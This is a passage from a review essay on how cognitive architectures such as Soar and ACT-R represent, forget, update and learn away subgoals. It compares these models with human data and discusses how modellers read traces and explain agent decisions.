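VanLehn and colleagues included Soar among the systems with this restriction. The restriction applies if a programmer gives each column its own substate. In Rosenbloom and colleagues' second subtraction program, though, the steps were separate operators that Soar could consider at any time. Such a program could borrow for every column before answering any of them, since Soar would only have to prefer one operator to another. The pupils' behaviour is therefore a problem for certain Soar models of subtraction rather than for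 the architecture.

### Forgetting the final step

People sometimes leave their card in a cash machine after taking the money, or leave the original in a photocopier after taking the copies. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, call this a postcompletion error, because the forgotten step comes after the person has achieved the main goal.

People usually remember to take their card when they get cash from a machine, but sometimes they forget, and a model with a goal stack has difficulty reproducing this pattern. If the model removes the goal "get cash" as soon as the cash appears, it also loses the step of taking the card, so it forgets the card every time. It never forgets the card if it keeps the goal until every step is complete.

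In Byrne and Bovair's model, the main goal keeps its steps active in memory. Once the person has the cash, the final step loses this support and may fade before the person carries it out. Altmann and Trafton accept this link but object to the model's fixed total amount of activation, which means that finished goals fade only when other memories take activation from them. All else being equal, people with less on their minds should therefore forget more, which seems unlikely.

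Altmann and Trafton's own model has a different difficulty. If people lost the cue for the final step whenever they achieved the main goal, they would forget the step most of the time. Altmann and Trafton suggest that with practice the preceding step becomes the cue, so that taking the cash reminds people to take the card. An interruption between the two steps should then be especially harmful. Such interruptions do make people forget the final step more often, but in one comparison a 45-second interruption was not reliably worse than a 15-second one. Losing the cue may therefore matter more than how long the goal has been fading.

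### Brain imaging

In 2002, Jon Fincham, Anderson and their colleagues scanned people who had learned a set strategy for a version of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. They used a computer model to predict when people would set and use goals. Activity in parts of the prefrontal, parietal and premotor cortex rose with the number of goal operations in the model.

In *Tracing Problem Solving in Real Time*, Anderson, Albert and Fincham (2005) scanned people as they solved the puzzle at their own pace. They focused on three brain regions that earlier work had matched to parts of ACT-R. Activity in the parietal region tracked changes in how people represented the problem, activity in the prefrontal region tracked retrieval from memory, and activity in the motor region tracked the preparation of movements.

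A brain region for retrieval fits well with the idea that people retrieve their goals from ordinary memory, but the imaging studies have the same limitation as the move times. A stack model and a retrieval model both do the most processing at the moves where people make new plans, so more brain activity at those moves is compatible with either. The researchers had also used ACT-R to decide what each region does, so the scans are a weak test between rival versions of ACT-R.

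*A Computational Model of Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, argues that theory has not kept up with new data from brain imaging and from patients with frontal lobe damage. It tests one model on both kinds of data and on the behaviour of healthy young adults. This is a harder test than fitting move times alone, because a mechanism that explains the pauses must also produce the right errors when part of it is damaged.

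### Hierarchical control without a perfect stack

Together, these experiments rule out a perfect stack as a theory of human memory. People forget goals, need more time to retrieve older ones, and depend on cues that a stack wouldn't use. The pupils' subtraction also shows that people sometimes choose an older goal when a newer one is available.

The evidence against an imperfect stack is less decisive. Vinod Goel and his colleagues modelled the Tower of Hanoi in 2001 with a stack whose goals could fade. Anderson and Douglass's model also keeps its goals in order, because each subgoal identifies its parent. The experiments on cues count against such models, but most of the experiments come from one laboratory, and they test a simpler kind of memory. People had to remember their next planned move during an unrelated task, but they didn't have to return from a subgoal to its parent goal.

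This evidence is consistent with people using subgoals. Altmann and Trafton's model uses the same hierarchy of goals as the stack model and explains the pauses by the time it takes to set up those goals. People can work through a hierarchy even if their memory sometimes fails, provided the board or their knowledge of the task helps them find their place again.

Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026) pose a more radical challenge in *No Plan, Yet Human*. They applied a robot control system to the Tower of London. The system makes no plan. It reacts to the current situation by gradient descent, adjusting its actions step by step to move closer to the target. Yet it predicts people's failures on the version of the puzzle that clinicians use to test planning. If a system without a plan has difficulty with the same problems, the difficulty of a problem isn't good evidence that people store subgoals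 while solving it. But to replace the hierarchical account, a reactive model would also have to explain why people take nearly ten seconds to make their first move in the Tower of Hanoi and only 2.5 seconds to make the second.

### Soar agents that can forget a goal

The human evidence counts against Soar's chain of substates only if we treat the chain as a theory of human memory. Soar's designers did want it to help explain human psychology, so the criticism is partly fair. But a robot doesn't need to forget its goals the way people do. If it stops to work out how to grip a block, a reliable record of why it needed the block is useful.

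In later work on Soar, some goals could be forgotten. Li and Laird (2013), in *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*, studied prospective memory, which means remembering to do something when the opportunity arises. Their Soar agent controlled a simulated robot that patrolled rooms, picked up objects and delivered them to other rooms. The agent stored its pending deliveries as facts in long-term memory and copied them into working memory, rather than representing them as substates.

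Soar can remove such facts from working memory when their activation gets too low. This is useful because rules match more slowly when working memory is large. Soar's long-term store of facts never loses anything, so the robot can always recover a delivery by searching for it. But an opportunity to make a delivery can trigger a rule only if the delivery is in working memory. A robot that has forgotten a delivery may therefore carry the right object through the right room with nothing to prompt a search.

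Li and Laird broke this circle by having the robot attend to its goals at moments that didn't depend on remembering them, either every 400 motor commands or whenever it entered a room. They took the second idea partly from evidence that people tend to recall their intentions when they move between activities, for example while walking to a meeting.

At these moments, one version of the robot rehearsed the deliveries still in working memory to keep them active. The table shows how many deliveries it completed with 16 rehearsals each time. A higher decay rate means faster forgetting.

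| Decay rate | Rehearsal every 400 commands | Rehearsal on entering a room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.38 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.42 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.46 | 4% | 0% |

Performance fell so sharply because this robot never searched long-term memory again after it lost a delivery. Rehearsing on entering each room also worked badly when the robot moved slowly, because more time passed between rehearsals. Rehearsing at regular intervals was less sensitive to speed but could take a lot of effort. In one case, with 64 rehearsals at a time, it used more than 9% of the robot's time.

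Another version retrieved all its unfinished deliveries from long-term memory instead. It did slightly worse than the rehearsing robot when forgetting was slow, but it kept making deliveries at much higher decay rates because it could recover the ones it had forgotten. The robot completed more deliveries when it retrieved at regular intervals than when it retrieved on entering a room, but it did so less efficiently. At a decay rate of 0.54, it needed 19.3 retrievals per completed delivery when retrieving at regular intervals, compared with 12.3 when retrieving on entering a room.

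Li and Laird tested how useful these strategies were to a robot and didn't compare its lapses with people's. Their design still brings Soar closer to the human evidence, because a pending task can leave working memory and return with the right prompt. It also makes the robot's goals harder to read, because a printout of working memory between retrievals could omit deliveries that the robot still had to make and would pursue again as soon as it entered the next room.

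## What happens to subgoals when the world changes and the agent learns

A robot that has forgotten a delivery is missing a goal from its working memory. An agent can also keep a subgoal after the reasons for it have gone. With practice, a subgoal can disappear from the record even though the agent still does what the subgoal required. Soar's developers treated outdated subgoals as a fault and fixed the problem, but they designed Soar's learning process to make subgoals unnecessary.

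### Subgoals that outlast their reasons

*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes a Soar agent that had to build a tower with block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. Block 2 was in the way, so the agent picked it up to put it on the table. A subtask found an empty space and recorded that it was empty. Block 3 then suddenly appeared in that space, under the gripper. The record didn't change, so the agent tried to put block 2 where block 3 already was. The example looks contrived, but it happened in an experimental system.

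The other example comes from TacAir-Soar, whose agents fly simulated military aircraft. They have more than 450 subtasks, and their goal stacks sometimes grow more than ten levels deep. When a pilot on patrol meets enemy planes and is free to use deadly force, it counts the planes on each side. It attacks defensively if the enemy has more planes and offensively otherwise. Suppose the enemy has one more plane, so the pilot chooses the defensive tactic, and then an enemy plane flees. The sides are now equal, but the pilot's stored count is out of date, so it keeps attacking defensively while its partners may expect an offensive attack.

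The problem arises because some facts in Soar have to persist. A conclusion drawn by an elaboration rule disappears when its conditions stop holding, but a running count must remain, since each new total replaces the one it was computed from. The pilot's total depended on facts in higher states, and nothing removed it when those facts changed.

The pilot's stack was still accurate in one sense, because the defensive tactic it showed was causing the pilot's manoeuvres. But the pilot's knowledge no longer supported that tactic, so someone reading the stack would learn what the pilot was doing and might wrongly conclude that it still had a reason to do it.

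Programmers could write a rule for each such case, such as one that deletes the count whenever a plane leaves. With hundreds of subtasks, they would have to foresee every way a change at one level could affect facts stored at another. Wray and Laird found that this took a lot of time and that programmers still missed cases, so agents failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce.

### Removing a subgoal when its basis changes

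Soar already had a partial safeguard. It recorded the facts that had led to a subtask and removed the subtask if any of them changed. But it fixed this list when the subtask began, so the list left out anything the agent relied on later. Wray and Laird's solution, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, extends the list as the agent works. In the pilot's case, it works like this:

1. The pilot starts counting planes in a subtask.
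2. It counts an enemy plane and stores the new total. Soar traces which facts in higher states led to that total, such as the radar contact and the type of aircraft, and adds them to the subtask's list.
3. Soar does the same each time the pilot stores another total.
4. An enemy plane flees, which changes a fact on the list. Soar deletes the level that holds the count, along with everything below it.
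5. The pilot still has to choose a tactic, so it counts again from the beginning. The two sides are now equal, and it attacks offensively.

Soar has worked this way since version 8. According to the Soar manual, which calls the list a goal dependency set, a fact from a higher state is listed only if the agent used it to create something that persists in the substate, because temporary conclusions don't need this protection. If a stored fact rests on a temporary conclusion, Soar traces that conclusion back to the higher-level facts behind it and lists those. For example, an exploration robot might store a decision to travel to a distant place partly because it has enough power. The power level is then listed, so if the power fails, Soar removes the substate that contains the decision.

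Soar can delete a whole subtask because one fact has changed. Wray and Laird argue that this usually wastes little, because in a well-divided task most of the facts within a subtask depend on the same things. Members of the Soar group had earlier tried a more precise method, which removed only the stored facts that the change affected. In a flight simulator, this method at least doubled the agent's computing time. It also used more and more memory, because Soar had to keep every replaced fact in case it needed to restore it.

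### The cost of keeping subgoals up to date

Wray and Laird measured the effects using agents that other people had built for the old version of Soar, which they changed only where the new version required it. The block-stacking agent built its tower from 981 different starting arrangements. In a smaller version of TacAir-Soar, a lead pilot and a wing pilot, who follows the lead, flew a ten-minute mission about 50 times each. The table gives averages per tower or per mission, with the old version first.

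| Agent | Number of rules | Rule firings | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacker | 188, then 175 | 720, then 856 | 0.41 s, then 0.39 s |
| Lead pilot | 591, then 539 | 2,438, then 2,064 | 1.7 s, then 1.0 s |
| Wing pilot | 591, then 539 | 16,540, then 6,321 | 12.6 s, then 2.2 s |

The block stacker lost 29 rules, including those for deciding when to end a subtask. It gained 16, mainly for choosing a subtask while holding a block, because Soar could now interrupt it at that point. The new version of Soar had exposed a gap in the old agent's knowledge, since that agent couldn't solve any problem that began with a block in its gripper.

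The safeguard accounts for only part of the wing pilot's large saving. Wray and Laird had to move the pilots' motor commands to the top state, where every subtask could access them, and the wing pilot then stopped sending the same command twice.

The pilots also became slower to launch missiles. After an enemy plane came within range, the old version launched in 0.27 seconds on average and the new one in 0.95, because the planes kept moving and Soar kept restarting parts of the task. No enemy planes escaped because of the delay, but in other tasks an interruption could do real harm. Wray and Laird mention a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. If Soar drops the cooking subtask, the agent needs a fact in the top state to record that the stove is on, and a rule that acts on it.

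When Wray and Laird repeated the episode with the moved block, the old agent failed. The new agent immediately dropped the subtask of putting block 3 on the table, since block 3 was already there, and put block 2 on block 3. Nobody had given the new agent any knowledge about blocks that move by themselves.

Stored facts in a level of Soar's stack are therefore more reliable than they used to be, because the higher-level facts they depend on still hold unless something has changed that the agent hasn't perceived. This guarantee doesn't cover the top state, which has no higher level for its facts to depend on. Programmers have to put anything the agent should remember in the top state, such as the last known position of an enemy plane, and write rules to remove it when it is out of date.

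The record is also more fragmented. The block stacker made 141 decisions per tower instead of 87 because Soar kept deleting and recreating subtasks. A reader has to distinguish subtasks that restarted because some detail changed from those the agent gave up.

### How Soar turns a subgoal into a rule

Chunking, Soar's process for learning new rules, uses the same kind of tracing. A subgoal exists to supply missing knowledge, so its end is a good time to store what Soar has learned. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and creates a new rule. The new rule's conditions are the facts from higher states that those rules tested, and its action is the result.

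On the eight-puzzle board with the rows 2 8 3, 1 6 4 and 7 _ 5, Soar used a subgoal to try sliding tile 6 down and gave the move a score of 1. Newell and colleagues show how Soar learned from this:

1. Soar began with the rule that had produced the score. This rule had tested where the tile belonged on the goal board, which existed before the subgoal, so Soar kept that test as a condition.
2. The score also depended on the board after the trial move. Soar had created that board inside the subgoal, so it traced back to the rule that had made it. This rule had tested the original board for the empty cell, the tile next to it and the proposed move, and Soar kept those tests too.
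3. The rule that had set up the trial had tested that Soar was evaluating a move in the eight puzzle. This also became a condition.
4. Soar replaced its internal labels for these particular objects with variables, so that the rule could match other objects.

In plain words, the learned rule is:

- If Soar is evaluating a move in the eight puzzle,
- and the move would slide a tile into the empty cell next to it,
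- and the tile is in that cell on the goal board,
- then give the move a score of 1.

The learned rule applies to any tile that is one move from its final cell. It doesn't test for the number 6 or the positions of the other tiles, because none of the rules behind the score tested them. In the shortest solution from this board, Soar later slides tile 2 right, tile 1 up and tile 8 left. Each move puts a tile into place, so the learned rule can score all three without a subgoal.

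At this stage, Soar may still reach a tie between the moves and need a subgoal to compare their scores. But that subgoal produces preferences for some moves over others, and Soar can turn these into rules too. Once it has these rules, the tie no longer occurs in similar situations. In 1987, users could let Soar learn from every subgoal at once or only from those at the bottom of the stack. With the second setting, the subgoal levels disappeared gradually, starting with the lowest.

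### How much work the learned rules save

On a harder eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 board positions without learning. With learning, it examined 15, because rules it learned on early moves helped with later ones. When it solved the problem again, it examined only the 10 positions on its path to the solution. Practice on a different eight-puzzle problem reduced the original 20 to 16.

Newell and colleagues also tested R1-Soar, their version of part of the industrial program for configuring computers. They gave it different numbers of handwritten rules for choosing between operators. The table shows how many decisions it made on one small task.

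| Handwritten rules for choosing | Without learning | While learning | After learning | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The number of decisions fell to seven when Soar repeated the same task, which mostly shows that it could store a solution. The middle column is better evidence of generalisation, because Soar could use a new rule there only if a similar problem came up later in the same run. Transfer between different tasks was weaker. When a larger version of R1-Soar learned from 15 customer orders, experience with one order had only a small effect on the others and sometimes slowed them down.

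Transfer also depends on how programmers describe the task. For one method of solving the eight puzzle, Soar needed 112 rules when they described the board as a grid of numbered cells, but only 61 when they described directly which tiles were next to each other and where each tile belonged. With the second description, a rule learned for one tile also worked for another on a different side of the board.

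Newell and colleagues based chunking on earlier models of human practice, and *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports a comparison with human data. In a reaction-time experiment, people saw ten lights and pressed the buttons for those that were on. With practice, their times followed a power law, falling quickly at first and then more slowly. Soar produced the same kind of curve when it learned only from the lowest subgoals and each decision was counted as a fixed amount of time. This fits the idea that people gradually stop needing subgoals as they practise, although other kinds of learning could produce a similar curve.

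### A new version of chunking

Laird reported in 2022 that Soar's developers had completely reimplemented chunking. The new method, explanation-based behavior summarization, is meant to produce rules that are as general as the reasoning in the substate allows, but no more general.

The old learning method recorded only the particular facts that rules had matched. The new one also records what the rules required of those facts, for example that one digit had to be smaller than another. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current manual, gives the example of a subtraction agent. One rule learned with the old method wrote 3 as the answer only when the current column was 0 minus 7 and the next two top digits to the left were 0 and 5, as in 500 − 127. The new rule applies whenever the top digit is too small and the agent has had to borrow across a zero, so it also works for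 602 − 5. The agent learned 1,263 rules with the old method and eight with the new one.

### Why subgoals disappear from the record

Before Soar learns, its goal stack shows that it has stopped to compare moves and which move it is trying out. After learning, Soar may make the same moves, but it selects them one after another, and the record no longer contains the comparisons that originally led to them. In R1-Soar, learning shortens this record from 1,731 decisions to seven.

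The shorter record is accurate because the practised agent no longer compares the moves. But the agent may have chosen between them earlier, so a missing subgoal doesn't show that the behaviour has no purpose or that the agent never considered an alternative.

A learned rule can also keep behaviour tied to a goal. The eight-puzzle rule still tests the goal board, so if we gave Soar a different target, the rule would score moves by whether they put tiles into their new places. Practice removed the subgoal of evaluating a move, but not the goal of reaching the target board. The practised Soar agent therefore differs from Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network, which did not represent what its actions were for. However, a learned rule tests the goal board only if at least one of the rules behind the original result did.

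Some subgoals still arise after practice. Soar doesn't learn when an outside event makes an impasse irrelevant, or when it deletes a substate because the facts behind it have changed. It also doesn't learn from decisions based on numerical preferences, because the same decision could turn out differently next time. A robot that takes several seconds to cross a room will still reach an impasse while it waits, however often it has crossed before. The goal stack of a well-practised robot might therefore consist mostly of subgoals created during such waits.

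Soar's defenders can reply that the information is still available in the learned rule. This is an ordinary if-then rule that a person can read, and Soar has tools that display the reasoning it came from. The stack kept no such record of a subgoal after it ended.

The reply works well for a single rule but less well for a whole system. Soar named the eight-puzzle rule "p0038" and wrote it with 11 conditions full of variables, so a reader needs to know Soar's notation and how the programmer represented the board. An agent with 1,263 rules for subtraction is hard to understand even if each rule is clear. The eight more general rules are easier to understand, but to explain one action, the reader still has to find out which rule fired and then look at reasoning from an earlier, possibly quite different occasion.

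### Learned rules that are wrong or slow

A learned rule is overgeneral if it leaves out something that the original result depended on. Steier and colleagues give the example of finding the highest number in a set by comparing the numbers one at a time. The search is over when no numbers are left to compare, which Soar detects by reaching an impasse. Soar can't practically trace all the reasons why no further rule fired, so it leaves them out of the learned rule. If 9 was the highest number the first time, the rule might pick 9 again in a set that also contains 12.

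Chunking can also learn a rule that omits a necessary condition when preferences affect whether an answer is correct. Traditionally, chunking left preferences out of learned rules, on the assumption that they only made a search faster. But suppose a robot is looking for a box, and a rule gives "report that there is no box" a worst preference. The robot then makes this report only after it has looked everywhere. A rule learned from the report could leave out the failed searches, and the robot might later report that there is no box without looking. Soar can now trace the preferences that were necessary for a choice and include the facts behind them in the learned rule.

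Tracing can't correct mistakes in the reasoning itself. Newell and colleagues note that the learned eight-puzzle rules preserve the flaw in the scores, which favour putting a tile into place even when that is the wrong move. Learning makes the flaw harder to notice, because the subgoal in which Soar applied the scores no longer appears. R1-Soar's overgeneral rules also sometimes led it down the wrong path. It recovered by further search, but in 1987 Soar had no general way to correct a bad rule.

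Outdated subgoals caused another kind of faulty rule. A driving robot might store one fact while a traffic light was red and another after it had turned green, then use both to reach a result. The learned rule would require the light to be red and green at once, so it would never fire. Soar uses the goal dependency set to prevent this, deleting the substate as soon as any fact used to derive something stored there changes.

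A correct rule can still slow Soar down, because matching a learned rule against working memory may take more time than the rule saves. Matching takes longer when many combinations of facts satisfy some of the rule's conditions. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* discusses this as the utility problem and presents a modified Soar in which using a learned rule provably takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces, within a fixed bound. Laird reports that creating rules in the current version of Soar adds minimal overhead and that the gains are much larger. Soar still leaves this kind of learning off by default.

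### How ACT-R combines rules

ACT-R has a similar process called production compilation, which Laird compares with chunking. It combines two rules that fire one after the other. Suppose a model is adding 47 and 36. One rule starts a memory retrieval for the sum of 7 and 6, and after the retrieval returns 13, another rule writes 3 and carries 1. Compilation can turn these into a single rule that writes 3 and carries 1 whenever the model has to add 7 and 6 in a column, without retrieving the sum.

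A subgoal could disappear in the same way. If one rule puts a subgoal in the goal buffer and the next tests it and acts on it, a rule combining the two might take the same action without setting the subgoal. But ACT-R's compilation combines only two rules at a time, so the model would need several rounds to replace a long series of steps, whereas Soar's chunking can summarise any number of rule firings in a substate at once. ACT-R also keeps less information about where a new rule came from, because it needs to store only the last rule that fired, while Soar records how each fact in working memory arose.

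The two architectures also differ in how soon they use new rules. Soar can use a new rule immediately, so one experience may be enough to remove a subgoal. ACT-R gives a new rule a low utility, a number that affects which rule it selects, and raises it each time the model learns the same rule again. It keeps using the original pair of rules until the new rule's utility is high enough. Gradual learning seems closer to how people acquire skills, and researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it so that it also learned a rule several times before using it. In a model that learns gradually, a subgoal could keep appearing through many rounds of practice after the model first learns a rule that makes it unnecessary.

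## How modellers inspected goal structures

A modeller can find out which subgoals remain after practice by printing a model's goals while it runs. Nobody can do this with a person, so psychologists have had to infer people's goals from what they say and the steps they take.

### Reading a Soar trace

As Soar runs, it prints each decision and indents the ones that belong to a substate. Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial chapter on planning, uses the water-jug problem as an example. The agent has a three-gallon jug and a five-gallon jug, and has to end up with exactly one gallon in the smaller one. Both jugs start empty, so it can fill either, and no rule ranks the two options. A simplified trace of its first decisions looks like this, with a column for depth instead of indentation:

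| Depth | Trace | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1: O: O1 (initialize-water-jug) | Soar selects an operator that sets up the empty jugs |
| 1 | 2: ==>S: S2 (operator tie) | It can't choose which jug to fill, so it creates a substate |
| 1 | 3: O: O4 (evaluate-operator) | It selects an operator for evaluating one of the options |
| 2 | 4: ==>S: S3 (operator no-change) | No rule can evaluate the option directly, so it creates another substate |
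| 2 | 5: O: O6 (fill) | It fills the jug in an internal copy of the problem |

"O" stands for operator and "S" for state, and labels such as O4 are Soar's internal names for particular objects.

A reader who knows these conventions can tell that Soar had no basis for choosing and is now trying out an option. The trace doesn't show which jug Soar is filling, because it gives only the operator's name. It also leaves out the target of one gallon, which the reader would have to find in working memory. Someone new to Soar might think the last line describes a real jug, since only the depth shows that this is a trial.

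In an earlier version of the program, the rules marked every operator as indifferent, so Soar chose at random and never reached a tie impasse. The trace of that version is a plain list of operators, which could look the same as the trace of a program written with a good reason for every move.

According to the *trace* page of Soar's command manual, the default trace setting prints states and operators. Users have to choose a higher setting to see which rules fired, and still higher settings to see changes to working memory and the preferences behind each choice.

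Soar's *print* describes a command that prints the current goal stack and another that lists the facts each substate depends on, which helps when subgoals disappear unexpectedly. Marinier, in *Debugging guidance*, recommends a command that names the rule that produced any given fact in working memory. He also warns that Soar programmers without a lot of experience will find it hard to know which of roughly 100 commands and other features are useful.

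Soar has an interactive explainer for learned rules. In an example from Soar's *explain*, a learned rule makes a robot move its gripper above a block. The rule has 14 conditions and summarises five earlier rule firings. A user can go through these firings one at a time and see where each condition came from. Soar's developers built the explainer because their improved learning method had made it much harder to understand how learned rules were formed.

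### Reading an ACT-R trace

An ACT-R trace lists a model's events by time. The ACT-R tutorial (2005) includes a trace from a model that has to determine whether it has studied the sentence "The lawyer is in the store". At time 0, the model selects a rule called Find-Person. The rule fires at 0.05 seconds and sends the vision module a request to find a location. The model then selects Attend-Person.

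This format makes it easy to compare a model's timing with a person's, but its lines don't show a goal or its parent. The reader has to open the goal buffer to see the model's current goal. ACT-R's graphical tools display the contents of each buffer and can also show why a rule doesn't match. Suspended goals aren't in the goal buffer, so the reader has to look for them in declarative memory.

### Inferring goals from what people say

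Newell and Simon developed a way to compare such traces with human thought. In their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, they asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and the solver knows that D is 5. They then analysed the recording, known as a protocol, in several steps:

1. They split the transcript into short phrases. One student's 20-minute protocol produced more than 300.
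2. They defined a problem space for the task. Its states were what the solver knew about the letters, and its operators included working through a column and assigning a digit to a letter.
3. They coded the phrases as operators or as changes in knowledge. If a solver said that two Ds make 10 and so T must be 0, they coded this as working through the right-hand column.
4. They drew the sequence of states as a graph, including the points where the solver gave up on an idea and went back.
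5. They wrote production rules to reproduce the sequence and checked where the rules and the solver differed.

In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy, though people often took longer. Performance did change when researchers asked people to explain their thoughts. A think-aloud protocol is therefore a reasonable guide to what people do when they work silently, as long as the researcher doesn't ask for reasons.

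A verbal protocol is incomplete because people don't mention every goal. If a solver silently moves disk 1 out of the way, the coder may infer the goal of freeing disk 2. But because that inference comes from the move, the goal can't count as independent evidence of why the solver made it. Anderson (1993) points out a related ambiguity in the word "state", which can mean the situation in the world or the solver's internal representation of it. Newell and Simon usually meant the internal representation, which a coder can't observe.

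Researchers can reduce these problems by having two people code the same protocol independently, without knowing what the model predicts. They can also write the rules from one part of a protocol and test them on another. Agreement between coders shows that they apply the scheme consistently, but both could still infer a goal that the solver never had.

### Inferring a student's goal from each step

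In the 1980s, Anderson's group began to build computer tutors that inferred goals while a student was still working. Their method, model tracing, compares each step the student takes with the steps that a rule-based model could take. Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 6 = 12:

1. The tutor finds all the rules that apply to the equation. Some represent correct steps, such as subtracting 6 from both sides, and others represent common mistakes.
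2. If the student writes 3x = 6, this matches the rule for subtracting 6. The tutor infers that the student was trying to isolate the term with x, and waits for the next step.
3. If the student writes 3x = 18, this matches a faulty rule that adds 6 to the right-hand side. The tutor can explain that particular mistake.
4. If no rule produces the student's step, the tutor can't tell what the student was trying to do. It can only say so or offer a hint.

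Sometimes several rules produce the same step. A student who solves x + 2 = 4 by writing x = 2 may have correctly subtracted 2 from 4 or wrongly divided 4 by 2. In cases like this, the group's tutor for the programming language LISP could have students pick what they had in mind from a menu.

In 1985, Anderson and Brian Reiser reported that the LISP tutor had 325 rules for planning and writing programs and 475 faulty versions of them. Even with these faulty rules, it could diagnose only 45% to 80% of students' errors, depending on the lesson. It could follow correct steps more easily because it corrected students as soon as they left a path it knew.

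Beginners took about 15 hours to get through the material with the tutor, compared with 26.5 hours on their own and 11.4 hours with a human tutor. This shows that the tutor's inferences were good enough to be useful, but not how often they were right, because immediate feedback might help a student even if the tutor inferred the wrong goal.

### Reading the goals of a simulated pilot

TacAir-Soar, the simulated pilot with more than 450 subtasks, was a much harder system to inspect than a puzzle solver. Wray and Laird give an example of its goal stack during a mission:

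| Level | Subtask | What the name leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | patrol | The pilot's orders and rules of engagement |
| 2 | intercept | Which enemy aircraft it is intercepting |
| 3 | attack (defensive) | Why it is attacking defensively |
| 4 | achieve-proximity | How close it needs to get |
| 5 | turn-to-heading | Which heading, and why that one |

Even a reader who does not know Soar can see that the pilot is turning to get close to an enemy aircraft and attack it. Seeing this requires the upper levels, because different tasks can use the same subtask, such as turning to a new heading.

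But the stack doesn't show that the pilot chose the defensive tactic because it had counted more enemy planes than friendly ones. It did the counting in earlier subtasks, which had ended by the time it attacked. A trace of the whole mission would show that the pilot had counted, though the subtask names don't include the totals. This matters because the count could become outdated, as happened before Soar's developers fixed the problem.

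Programmers can make a large agent easier to follow by organising its files around its goals. Marinier's *General guidance* describes giving each operator its own file and each goal its own folder, so that the folders mirror the goal hierarchy. Operators that serve several goals can go in a separate folder. This helps a reader find the rules for a subtask, but the reader still has to work out which ones mattered on a particular occasion.

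### Debrief: an agent that explains its decisions

After a mission, a pilot has to describe what happened and justify important decisions. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) presents Debrief, a system that allowed TacAir-Soar to do the same. Johnson didn't use a trace of the rules that had fired, because earlier explanation systems that did had given users too much programming detail and too little information about the subject itself.

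For example, a user could read a summary of the mission, select the sentence "I started using my weapons" and ask why. Debrief then worked out the answer by experiment:

1. It reconstructed the situation in which the pilot had made the decision. During the mission, it had stored each important decision along with the facts that had changed since the last one.
2. It ran the pilot's own rules on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that they led to the same decision.
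3. It removed one fact from the copy and ran the rules again. If the pilot now chose a different action, the fact had mattered.
4. If the fact was about a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief removed the object's features one at a time.
5. It reported the facts that had mattered, in English, along with an action the pilot might have taken in a slightly different situation.

In this case, Debrief needed two simulations to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five more to identify which facts about it did. These included that the aircraft was known to be hostile and that the pilot had permission to attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might otherwise have flown closer to the aircraft. The user could then ask why the pilot believed it had permission, and Debrief would answer that the pilot had identified the aircraft electronically and a surveillance plane had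 confirmed that it was hostile.

Debrief's explanations are better evidence about causes than a printed stack, because Debrief changes the facts in simulation and observes what the pilot does. Soar also learns from these simulations, so explaining similar decisions later takes less work.

Johnson notes that Debrief may miss a reason that is an absence, such as no friendly aircraft being in the way, unless programmers record the absence as an explicit fact. Removing one fact at a time can also miss reasons when each is sufficient on its own. If either of two radar reports would have been enough to justify an attack, removing one doesn't change the decision, and Debrief could report that neither mattered. Debrief can show that a fact affected the decision, but it can't explain why a good pilot should care about that fact.

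Johnson had fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve evaluate the explanations. The pilots found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and building confidence in it. They often wanted to question the beliefs behind a decision, so Johnson added a way to do that. They weren't very concerned about the explanations' clumsy English.

This is encouraging, because the evaluators knew a lot about flying and could follow the agent's reasoning in their own terms. But Johnson gives no figures and no comparison with pilots who had only watched the mission. Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding, since a convincing explanation could make people trust a faulty agent. Debrief took more than 1,700 rules and could explain 66 types of event, even though TacAir-Soar already had an explicit goal stack. This suggests that modellers could not explain much of the agent's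 behaviour from the stack alone.

### How legible were these goals?

A goal stack is readable largely because of the words the programmer chose. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which described what they hoped the program would do. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Likewise, if we replaced "attack (defensive)" with "G0034" throughout TacAir-Soar, a newcomer would learn very little from the stack.

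Modellers can reply that all technical writing relies on well-chosen words, and that readers can check a program's words against its behaviour. If a subtask called "attack (defensive)" makes the simulated pilot fly straight at the enemy, a real fighter pilot will notice. This reply is convincing for an expert who sees the subtask in many situations, but less so for someone who reads one printout and has no way of knowing what a defensive attack should look like.

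Outsiders also need to understand what the architecture does with a goal. *Understanding ACT-R*, written from an outsider's perspective, notes that ACT-R's theory leaves basic points unspecified, such as whether a link between two memory chunks always works in both directions. Gall and Frühwirth (2015), in *A Refined Operational Semantics for ACT-R*, argue that formally analysing an ACT-R model requires a precise definition of how the system runs, and that the lack of one had allowed ad hoc technical features into the original program. A reader who understands everything in a goal buffer could therefore still mispredict what the model will do next.

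#### Different goals can produce the same behaviour

Even if a model's goals are clearly written, they may not be the ones a person uses. In 1975, Simon showed that people could reach the same perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with several quite different strategies, including goal recursion, rules based on what the board looks like, and a memorised pattern of moves. Move times help narrow down which strategy a person used, but two models that store goals differently have fitted the same times equally well.

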